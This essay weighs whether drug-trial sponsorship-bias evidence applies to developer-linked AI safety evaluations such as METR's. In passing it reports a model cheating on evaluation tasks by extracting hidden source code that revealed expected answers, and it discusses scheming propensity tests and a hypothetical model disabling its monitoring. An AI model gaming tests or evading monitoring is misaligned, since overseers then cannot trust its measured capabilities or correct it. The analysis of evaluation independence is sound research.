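# How far evidence of sponsorship bias in drug trials applies to AI safety evaluations

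## Drug trials, AI safety evaluations and the argument that links them

A drug trial measures what a medicine does to the people who take it, and the company that hopes to sell the medicine often pays for the trial. Over the past few decades, medical researchers have compared trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others, and found that the manufacturers' trials favoured their products more often. This is called sponsorship bias, a systematic tilt in a study's results or conclusions towards the interests of whoever pays for or supports it. A sponsor can introduce this bias without fraud, for example by comparing its drug with a weak rival treatment or by publishing only the trials that went well.

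AI safety evaluations are much newer than drug trials. A developer, meaning a company that trains and sells AI models, lets an outside body (the evaluator) test a model, often before its public release, and the evaluator reports on how dangerous the model appears. Most of this work relies on developer-granted access, which is permission to work with unreleased models, internal data or staff on terms the developer agrees to and can end. Critics see a resemblance to drug trials and argue that if a drug company's money biases its trials, a developer's access may well bias AI evaluations, in which case readers should trust the reassuring ones less.

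### One trial and one evaluation

Eli Lilly makes tirzepatide, an injected drug for diabetes and obesity, and sponsored a trial of it called SURMOUNT-3. Lilly registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public list of trials, so outsiders could learn that it existed even if its results never appeared. *Tirzepatide after intensive lifestyle intervention in adults with overweight or obesity* reports that 579 adults who had lost at least 5% of their weight in a 12-week diet and exercise programme were randomly assigned to weekly tirzepatide or a placebo. Neither patients nor staff knew who was getting which. After 72 weeks, the tirzepatide group had lost a further 18.4% of its weight on average, and the placebo group had gained 2.5%.

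A later analysis that pooled SURMOUNT-3 with two sister trials, *Achieving BMI <25 kg/m2 was associated with reduced predicted risk*, discloses, as journals ask, that Lilly funded the work and took part in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing. This doesn't make the weight loss unreal, since a gap of about 21 percentage points against a placebo is hard to produce by slanting an analysis. But Lilly was involved at every stage, and everybody knew which result it wanted.

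The AI case is messier. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it the finished model and a "railfree" version (without the usual safety restrictions) through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In addition, OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

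METR then tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

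OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's text before publication. The informal understanding was that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR reports that it did not change any conclusions or its tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

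Lilly paid the testers, but OpenAI did not. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, though developers have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use. In both cases, a company with a stake in the outcome supplied something the testers needed and had a say in the text.

### Who evaluates AI models, and for what

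METR works alongside other nonprofits such as SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks. Commercial firms have begun to join them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, the consultancy, would test Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

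The arrangements are changing quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. That makes METR an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with this level of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A developer that grants deeper access can still control what is published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

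Evaluators assess four different things. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or automating AI research. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was mostly of this kind. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that companies increasingly rely on outsiders for these tests but often give them limited access, information and time. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks in that time. It then drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

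A capable model may still behave well, so evaluators also assess a model's tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on a model's tendency to subvert its own developer. Apollo Research wants developers to be able to show that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests find no propensity for it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitoring of the model's reasoning would catch it. Outsiders could in principle run the tests, but the evidence on the other three points is in the developer's training records, logs and monitoring systems.

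Safeguard assessments examine the protections around a model, such as filters meant to stop it from answering requests for weapon designs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two government institutes looked for weaknesses in the company's systems, using national security expertise that few private testers have.

Assessments of overall risk combine evidence on capabilities, tendencies and safeguards to judge how likely serious harm is. Sometimes the evaluator writes its own assessment, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Sometimes it reviews the developer's, as in March 2026, when METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, working from an unredacted copy. A slight bias is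 harder to spot in an overall risk judgment than in a capability test, which can produce a number, because the judgment depends on weighing many kinds of evidence, much of it from the developer.

### The argument from drug trials

On 28 November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman explicitly compared AI with other industries in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He was criticising an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than a hundred people had signed. Under the letter's conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluators embedded in them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Bak-Coleman thinks these conditions overlook how the field is structured. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff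 move among all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a friendly charity stood between them and the body that checked their conduct. He asks the same about tobacco and drugs, linking the word "pharmaceuticals" to the Cochrane systematic review of industry sponsorship. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, that review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials.

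Bak-Coleman's test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less after learning of the connections, wording he takes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. He says this is a claim about public trust, and he does not claim that METR's findings are off by any particular amount. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues discuss mechanisms in more detail in an earlier article, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). They cite the drug, tobacco and soda evidence together and add that technology companies control the data that outside researchers need. They also describe "industrial selection", in which a company supports only researchers whose honest views already suit it, so it doesn't need to pressure anyone.

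People have also used the comparison with medicine to think about how to design AI audits. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which the researcher Deb Raji pointed to the US drug regulator as an instructive case.

Neither of Bak-Coleman's texts sets out the whole inference from drug trials to AI safety evaluations. Written out, the transfer argument has four premises:

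1. The interested party supplies something the tester needs.
2. Outsiders can count the studies carried out, published or not.
3. Different parties test the same product many times.
4. The interested party wants one known result.

From these it concludes that readers should discount developer-linked evaluations in the developer's disfavour, by roughly the amount that researchers have found for drugs.

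The premise about supply looks the most secure. A drug company provides money and often the drug, and an AI developer provides the model and often information. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's capabilities. The dispute is over whether access gives a company as much influence over a tester as payment does. METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by philanthropic grants, so if it lost a developer's goodwill, it would lose work but not income.

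ClinicalTrials.gov gives each trial an identifying number, so anyone can ask what became of it and notice if its results are missing. METR's list of its model evaluations has fifteen entries, twelve marked as partnerships with a developer and three as involving no company. Because the list covers only published reports, it does not include evaluations that were started and abandoned.

Repeated tests of the same product make it possible to separate the sponsor's effect from the product's. If company trials of a drug come out better than independent trials of the same drug, sponsorship may be the reason. On METR's list, all three evaluations without company involvement are of DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, while the partnerships are with American developers. A difference in results between the two groups could therefore come from the models as easily as from the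 kind of access METR had. A model may also change between testing and release. METR's (2026) summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, contains observations from 23 September on an early version.

Lilly clearly wanted one result, which was more weight loss on tirzepatide than on placebo. It is much less clear which time horizon OpenAI would have wanted METR to report, because 11 hours makes GPT-5.6 Sol look safer, while 270 hours makes it look like a better product.

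### Existence, direction and size

The conclusion of the transfer argument combines three claims that need separating. The first is that a developer's involvement biases what evaluations report, the second is that this bias is towards reassuring results, and the third is that it is about as large as in drug trials.

A made-up example shows why a reader who wants to discount a result needs all three. Suppose an evaluator free of influence passes 90% of safe models and, by mistake, 10% of dangerous ones. Someone who thought a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous should be 90% confident that it is safe once it passes. If the developer's influence raised the pass rates to 95% for safe models and 30% for dangerous ones, a pass would justify only 76% confidence, a discount of 14 percentage points. If the influence instead made the evaluator more alarmist, lowering the pass rates to 70%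 and 5%, a pass would justify 93% confidence, and a reader who applied the drug-trial discount would be correcting in the wrong direction.

The claim that bias exists requires less than the claim that it runs in a particular direction. Bias requires only that the developer has some influence over the tester and some interest in using it. The developer doesn't have to want the same kind of result every time. One that wanted a reassuring finding on biological weapons and an impressive one on programming might bias both. Predicting the direction of bias requires knowing which result the developer wants from each kind of assessment.

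Estimating the size of the bias takes the most evidence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 85 of 106 trials funded partly by industry. The odds of a favourable result were therefore 2.9 times as high in the first group. Even with 409 trials, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 5.4, and the comparison group still had some industry funding. An equivalent figure for AI would require many evaluations, a record of who was involved in each, and products similar enough to compare.

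If outsiders cannot count AI evaluations, the drug figure is not a reliable estimate of the size of the bias in them. This does not mean that the bias is smaller. Public registration makes it harder for a drug company to hide an unfavorable trial, and where no such register exists, an AI developer has more room to hide an unfavorable evaluation. The inability to count evaluations therefore does not weaken the claim that the bias exists, and may strengthen it.

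## What the drug-trial studies found and what made their findings possible

In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and three colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the systematic review that Bak-Coleman linked to, for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The review pooled the results of 75 papers, each of which sorted a set of drug or medical device studies by sponsor and compared the groups' results.

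They reported the pooled answers as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of studies with some feature in one group, divided by the share in another group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies did.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
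|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Harms results favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The efficacy ratio is the best supported of these, and the reviewers rated the evidence for it as moderate in quality. If the whole gap were bias, about a fifth of the favourable results in sponsored studies would not have been favourable under another funder. The ratio measures only how often studies favoured the product, not how much the sponsor's involvement inflated the measured benefit. Nineteen papers reported effect sizes, but in ways too different for the reviewers to combine.

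A study's conclusions, meaning what its authors write about the results, favoured the sponsor slightly more often than the results did. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, by a ratio of 0.83. At that ratio, if 90% of independent studies had conclusions that fitted their results, about 75% of sponsored ones would. Some of the bias therefore enters after measurement, when someone decides how to describe the results.

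### The harms estimate

The drug-trial evidence on harms is the most relevant to AI safety evaluations. Harms results show whether a drug hurts people, which is much closer to what a safety evaluator asks about a model than whether the drug works. The nearest AI equivalent of an efficacy result is a benchmark score showing that a model can do useful work.

The pooled harms ratio of 1.37 is higher than the ratio for efficacy, but it rests on four papers, and the reviewers rated that evidence as very low in quality. The interval ranges from sponsored studies reporting reassuring harms results about a third less often than other studies to reporting them nearly three times as often. An earlier edition of the review, which covered 48 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.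 The 2017 update did not confirm this.

Four papers are too few to tell whether sponsors influence harms results. Neither figure from the Cochrane review can be usefully applied to safety evaluations, because the efficacy figure measures something different and the harms figure is close to useless as an estimate.

### Why the usual quality checks miss it

Medical reviewers use a standard set of questions to judge whether a trial's methods could have distorted its result. They ask whether the researchers generated the order of treatments randomly and hid it from the staff enrolling patients. They also ask whether patients and staff were kept from knowing who was getting which treatment (blinding), whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported only some of the outcomes they had measured. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies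 on most of these points, but the sponsored studies did better on blinding.

The sponsored studies looked at least as sound as the others but favoured the product more often. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that standard "risk of bias" assessments cannot explain this bias. Lisa Bero, one of the five reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias in its own right.

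The explanation is that the checks assess whether a trial answered its question fairly, and a sponsor can strongly influence the result by choosing the question. Besides picking a weak rival drug, it can choose too low a dose of a strong one, patients who are likely to respond, or a trial too short for side effects to appear. A reviewer reading the published trials also won't see the ones the sponsor left unpublished. The sponsor usually runs the trial as well. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the share of industry trial spending that goes to contract research organisations, companies that carry out trials for a fee, at roughly 70 to 75%. Sponsorship in these comparisons therefore usually means direct control over the trial, and only sometimes a grant to a university team that works independently.

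An audit of an AI evaluator's methods could find nothing wrong even if the developer had already shaped the result by choosing which model to share and for how long. The drug figures also describe the effect of sponsors that pay for a study and usually manage it too, which is more involvement than METR describes in its own work.

### Odds ratios, and a figure that sounds larger than it is

Other studies in this literature report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports an odds ratio of 2.9. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.2% of those with mixed funding, which is a risk ratio of only 1.15.

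The researchers used odds instead. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The odds of a favourable result were 279 to 24, or 11.6, for the trials with only industry funding and 85 to 21, or 4.0, for the mixed group. Dividing 11.6 by 4.0 gives an odds ratio of 2.9. Because favourable results were so common, the odds ratio is far larger than the risk ratio for the same trials. The difference between this 2.9 and Cochrane's 1.27, which is a risk ratio, is therefore not evidence that sponsorship bias has grown.

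The researchers say their results do not necessarily prove bias, but they found that studies with weaker designs favoured sponsors more often. Among industry-funded studies, 90 of 92 without random assignment (98%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 274 of 317 randomised trials (86%).

Part of the gap in studies like these may come from companies choosing to test drugs that were already likely to succeed. Comparing trials of different drugs cannot separate this effect from bias, because the sponsored drugs may be better.

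### The same drugs under different funders

One way around the problem is to compare trials of the same drugs that have different funders. Statins, which lower cholesterol, suit this well because several companies sell competing statins and pay for trials that compare them.

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, collected 192 published trials that compared a statin with another drug, most often another statin. They called the newer statin the test drug and the older one the comparator. Industry funded 95 of the trials. Among these, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were 20 times as high when its maker had paid as when the comparator's maker had (confidence interval 4 to 93). The odds of a conclusion favouring it were 35 times as high (7 to 168). Because companies paid for all the trials in this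 analysis, differences between corporate and university research in budget or competence can't account for the gap.

A press release from UCSF (2007), the university where Bero worked, said that trials favouring the test drug were "about 20 times more likely" to be funded by that drug's maker. Most people would read that as a risk ratio, but the figure is an odds ratio. Suppose 20% of the trials funded by the rival drug's maker favour the test drug, which is odds of 1 to 4. Odds 20 times as high are 5 to 1, or 83% of trials. Trials funded by the test drug's maker would then be about four times as likely to favour it, which is still a large difference.

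Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, reached a different conclusion about the same class of drugs. They pooled 183 statin trials, 146 of them industry-sponsored, in a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons between two drugs with indirect comparisons through a third treatment, such as a placebo. They analyzed the average fall in LDL cholesterol separately for each dose of each statin. Industry and non-industry trials differed by an average of 1.77 mg/dL, with an interval of −11.12 to 7.66, which includes zero. Naci and colleagues acknowledge that this test had little power to detect bias, but they think it is unlikely that they missed an effect because the two groups' results matched closely for each statin and dose.

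They also object to the word "bias" for what earlier studies had counted. Bias means that a study overestimates or underestimates the true effect, and a sponsor's drug can win more often even when every trial measures the effect accurately. AstraZeneca paid for every head-to-head trial of its rosuvastatin against Pfizer's atorvastatin. If rosuvastatin is stronger at the doses in those trials, the results in its favor are accurate.

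I think the two statin studies are compatible. Bero and colleagues counted which drug won, while Naci and colleagues asked whether a given dose of a given drug lowered cholesterol by the same amount regardless of who paid for the trial. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared doses of unequal strength. A company that tests a strong dose of its own drug against a weak dose of a rival's will win, even if every measurement in the trial is correct.

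LDL cholesterol is also a laboratory reading, which leaves a sponsor little room for interpretation. Many other measurements in medicine and AI leave more room. For example, METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely.

### Antidepressants and the funder's effect

Psychiatric drug trials have relatively subjective outcomes, because a clinician scores each patient's symptoms on a rating scale. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) studied 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, many of which tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders.

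One pair is venlafaxine, which Wyeth sold as Effexor, and fluoxetine, Eli Lilly's Prozac. Wyeth alone funded 14 trials comparing them, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with other funding. That is 86% against 33%, a risk ratio of 2.6 and an odds ratio of 12. But there were only 17 trials, and if the funder made no difference, a random draw of three of them would contain at most one Effexor win about 12% of the time. This pair alone is weak evidence, which is why Oostrom needed hundreds of trials.

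The method for combining them is a difference between differences. In trials that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on the antidepressant paroxetine responded, against 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is therefore 14 points. To do this for every pair at once, Oostrom fitted an equation of this form:

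efficacy = α + β × sponsored + controls + (a constant for this drug in this pair) + error

"Sponsored" equals 1 if the drug's maker was involved in the trial and 0 if not. The constant accounts for how well the drug does against the alternative it was tested against, so β reflects only differences between trials that compare the same drug with the same alternative. Efficacy is the drug's advantage, in standard deviations, over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial if there was no placebo.

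Oostrom estimated β, the effect of sponsorship, at 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35 in the data. A sponsored drug was 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, from a base of 39%. The effect was 83% of the average advantage among pairs where every trial had industry funding, compared with 39% where at least one trial had none. That makes sense if each company tilts trials towards its own drug, because comparing two rivals' trials then combines both tilts.

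The headline estimate is less solid than it looks. It fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which the data could not distinguish from zero. The design also depends on the sponsored and unsponsored trials of a pair being equally good tests, because funders were not assigned to trials at random. Oostrom checked the obvious ways this assumption could fail. For instance, restricting the data to trials published after the drug's approval gave 0.145.

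### Unpublished trials and preregistration

Oostrom had data on each trial's dose, length and size, and on the patients' age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate. These characteristics were similar in sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair, and together they accounted for about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the interval ran from −38% to 45%. Unrecorded features, such as how closely staff monitored the patients, could matter more.

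Selective publication explained much more. Oostrom's data included 77 unpublished trials, found through regulators, company websites and similar sources. When a drug's maker was involved, trials in which the drug did well were more likely to be published, but this link was weak when the maker was not involved. Comparisons of journal articles with companies' submissions to regulators also suggest that trials with favorable results are more likely to be published.

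The share of the effect that missing trials explain depends heavily on how many are missing. Counting each of the 77 known unpublished trials once reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Oostrom then searched ClinicalTrials.gov and found 163 antidepressant trials, registered between 2006 and 2010, that met the study's criteria. The data contained results for 23% of them, or roughly one in four. If each known unpublished trial stands for four, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in the data stands for four, and the missing ones all resemble the unpublished trials that surfaced, it falls by about 90%. That last calculation counts each unpublished trial 19 times, so I would treat 90% as the far end of a range and not as a finding. Without a registry, Oostrom could not have estimated how many trials were missing.

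If missing trials cause much of the bias, requiring companies to announce trials in advance should shrink it. In 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the change to about 0.07 after it, a statistically significant drop. Preregistered trials showed almost no sponsorship effect, compared with 0.19 standard deviations for the others, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Only about an eighth of the sample was registered.

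Other things changed besides preregistration. A 2007 US law required companies to report results, and attitudes to openness were shifting anyway. Oostrom calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right, but it is still the best evidence in these studies that a disclosure rule can reduce sponsorship bias without changing who funds the trials.

### What a measurement of sponsorship bias needs

These designs worked because medicine happened to have five things: many trials, declared funders, an independent comparison group, a fixed product and a known favourable result. Each was lacking in some of the drug literature, and those cases show how the estimate changes without it.

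These findings depended first on the number of studies. Bero and colleagues detected an effect with 95 industry-funded trials, but their confidence interval ran from 4 to 93. Cochrane's reviewers had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether there was an effect. A few dozen studies would also be too few to reliably detect a bias of the size they found for efficacy. If 60% of independent studies and 76% of sponsored ones favour a product, a researcher needs roughly 130 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

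Researchers also need to know who paid for each trial so they can sort trials by funder, and most reports of clinical trials declare this. Disclosure was worse than usual in the statin trials, 37% of which named no funder. Bero and colleagues calculated that their result would disappear only if the test drug's rival had funded nearly all the undisclosed trials that favoured the test drug, and the test drug's maker had funded nearly all those that did not. That is hard to believe, so the finding holds despite the missing disclosures. Only 20 of the 95 trials that declared industry funding described the sponsor's role, which could range from supplying the drug to writing the paper.

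Independent comparison groups are hard to find. The study of highly cited trials had none, because a trial without an industry sponsor has no sponsor's product to favour. In Oostrom's data, only 54 of the 509 published trials, about 11%, had no sponsored drug. Rival companies can stand in for independent funders, as they did for statins, if their interests are opposed and they test each other's products.

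To compare drug trials by sponsor, the product has to stay the same from one trial to the next. Venlafaxine is the same molecule whether Wyeth or a university gives it to patients. Even so, the statin dispute was partly about dose, and Naci and colleagues had to treat each dose of a drug as a separate treatment to make a fair comparison.

Finally, the researcher must know in advance which result the sponsor wants. This is easy when a company tests its own drug against a placebo, but harder when two companies are involved. When Bero and colleagues compared all the industry-funded statin trials with all the rest, they found no clear difference. They found the 20-fold odds ratio only after matching each funder to its product.

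A sponsor's interests can change with the stage of research, so knowing who the sponsor is may not be enough to predict the direction of bias. *Nonindustry-sponsored preclinical studies on statins yield greater efficacy estimates than industry-sponsored studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled animal experiments and found the reverse of the pattern in human trials of the same class of drugs. A plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if an animal study overstates the drug's benefit, while an academic laboratory gains from a striking result.

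## Access and relationships in place of payment

Drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, but AI developers do not pay METR to test their models. Critics who apply the drug evidence to METR therefore need to show that something other than money gives developers influence over its findings.

Some evaluators do charge. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges the parties it works for a fair market price. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from those parties outside its contracts. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in that developer's evaluation. Being paid for its work puts Apollo in a similar position to a contract research organisation, so the drug evidence applies to it more directly than to METR.

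### What developers supply besides money

The terms of access can change a finding even if nobody at the evaluator feels any pressure. The developer decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, and with what inside information. If a model tries to disable its monitoring in 1% of test runs, an evaluator with time for 500 runs would almost certainly see it, but one with time for 50 would miss it about 60% of the time and could honestly report finding nothing. Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can pay to use it like any other customer, but developers don't generally sell access to internal logs or to versions without the usual safety restrictions.

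Developers also give evaluators free usage. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens used to test the donor's own model are like the pills a drug maker supplies for a trial. Tokens used for other research and engineering are more like a grant, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them. If METR lost a developer's goodwill, it could therefore lose resources as well as work. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Free tokens could create that kind of dependence if they are worth enough, but METR's page about itself gives no figure.

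The hope of being invited back is probably a stronger influence. An evaluator that wants to test next year's unreleased model needs the developer's invitation, and it may soften this year's report to improve its chances. Even a researcher who cares only about public safety might drop a minor criticism to keep access that could later reveal a major problem. Refusing fees and selling shares wouldn't remove that motive.

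Developers can also influence results by choosing which evaluators to invite, which is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims as relying entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement, but it is closer to the truth for unreleased models, which outsiders normally can't test without the developer's agreement. Developers may also choose when to invite evaluators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public.

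Employment can influence individual evaluators. Developers hire people with the same skills as evaluators, so a member of an evaluation team may hope to work for the company under test, or may have worked there already. Someone who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. Past employment is harder to interpret, because a former employee might be loyal or resentful, or might simply know where to look for problems.

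Donors are the most indirect channel of influence. METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but the rule does not cover donors who own shares in a developer without working there. Such a donor could lose money if METR published something alarming. This would change a particular report only if METR's staff knew about the shares and expected the donor to care more about them than about safety. That seems unlikely for an organisation with as many funders as METR, which lists charitable foundations, pooled funds, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. Donors' interests are more likely to affect which evaluators get started and which survive. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for independent assessments as unpredictable and insufficient, so each donor matters more to the organisations that depend on philanthropy.

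### Trials where the maker only supplied the drug

The closest medical comparison for METR is a trial in which the manufacturer supplies the drug but someone else pays for the study. Medical researchers have hardly studied whether this biases results. PLOS Blogs' *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* describes a 2022 review by Scott Graham and colleagues of evidence on whether the amount and type of industry support matter. They found no study that adequately measured the effect of different amounts of support, and very little on different types. Only one small study had looked at supplied medication, and it did not show an effect.

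One small study could easily miss a real effect, and donating drugs alone is likely to have a smaller effect than both paying for a trial and running it.

The Cochrane review can't settle the question either, because it doesn't define sponsorship precisely or separate its types. Some of its papers may have counted trials with donated drugs as sponsored, while others may have counted them as independent. If donated drugs cause little bias, counting those trials as sponsored would lower the sponsored group's average bias. If donated drugs do cause bias, counting the trials as independent would raise the independent group's average. In either case, the reported gap between the groups would understate the effect of full sponsorship, and it would not show the effect of donated drugs alone.

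Hilda Bastian, who wrote the PLOS post, doesn't think that free medication alone compromises a publicly funded trial, though she would like to know whether it biases the results. She wrote the post because manufacturers had withheld tafamidis, which treats a rare heart condition and costs more than a quarter of a million dollars a year in the United States. Philip Kranz and colleagues at IQWiG, Germany's health technology agency, write that the manufacturers have not been providing it for trials of potential competitors. They estimate that buying the drug for a medium-sized trial in Germany would add €40 million a year to the cost. Some developers of rival drugs have instead run placebo trials in countries where tafamidis is unavailable or health systems don't pay for it. As a result, agencies like IQWiG lack adequate head-to-head data to tell which drug is better for patients.

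The manufacturers of tafamidis affected which trials exist by refusing to supply the drug, though the case involves no bias within any single trial. An AI developer has more of this power, because a wealthy enough research group can buy tafamidis but not an unreleased model.

| Arrangement | Who pays the testers | Who runs the tests | Can the testers get the product elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
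| Typical manufacturer-funded trial | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or its contractor | Usually not before approval |
| Independently funded trial with a donated drug | A public body or charity | The researchers | Yes, at the market price |
| METR's evaluation of an unreleased model | Donors | METR | No |

METR's evaluations resemble donated-drug trials in who pays and who runs the tests, so they should be less biased than typical industry trials. But like industry trials, they have only one possible supplier, so the supplier's wishes should matter more. No one has measured the net effect, and the only study of a similar arrangement was too small to show whether the effect was negligible or substantial.

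### Independence by permission

Access can limit even researchers who take no money, as a large collaboration in social media research shows. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected politics. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over their papers' conclusions, but Meta's staff held the raw data and did much of the work of running the analyses.

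Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research sound but described the academics' position as "independence by permission". They could say what they liked about the questions they studied, but Meta could limit those questions and knew far more about what its data could show. Wagner did not think the project was a good model for future collaborations between companies and universities.

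He objects to limits on what researchers get to ask. An outsider who doesn't know that a dataset exists cannot request it or tell readers that it is missing. An AI evaluator has the same problem with a developer's internal records. Employee-like access should reduce it, since an embedded evaluator can look around and talk to staff, but the developer can still withdraw that access.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a possible effect on the results of the election studies. In one experiment, people who stopped using the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time if leaving the platform had no effect, which normally counts as statistically significant. The researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised the figure to 7.6%, and reported the result as not significant. Meta's own research on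 the benefits of its products had used looser standards, including a 10% threshold in a study of well-being.

This is weak evidence that access changed the finding, because correcting for many comparisons is good practice and careful academics with no connection to Meta might have done the same. But the comparison shows that using different standards for benefits and harms can make a product look better, even when each standard is defensible in its own study. An AI evaluator could create the same imbalance by requiring stronger evidence to report a dangerous capability than to report its absence.

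### What METR disclosed about its Frontier Risk Report

METR has described how its relationships with developers affected one of its projects, the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The four participating developers let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

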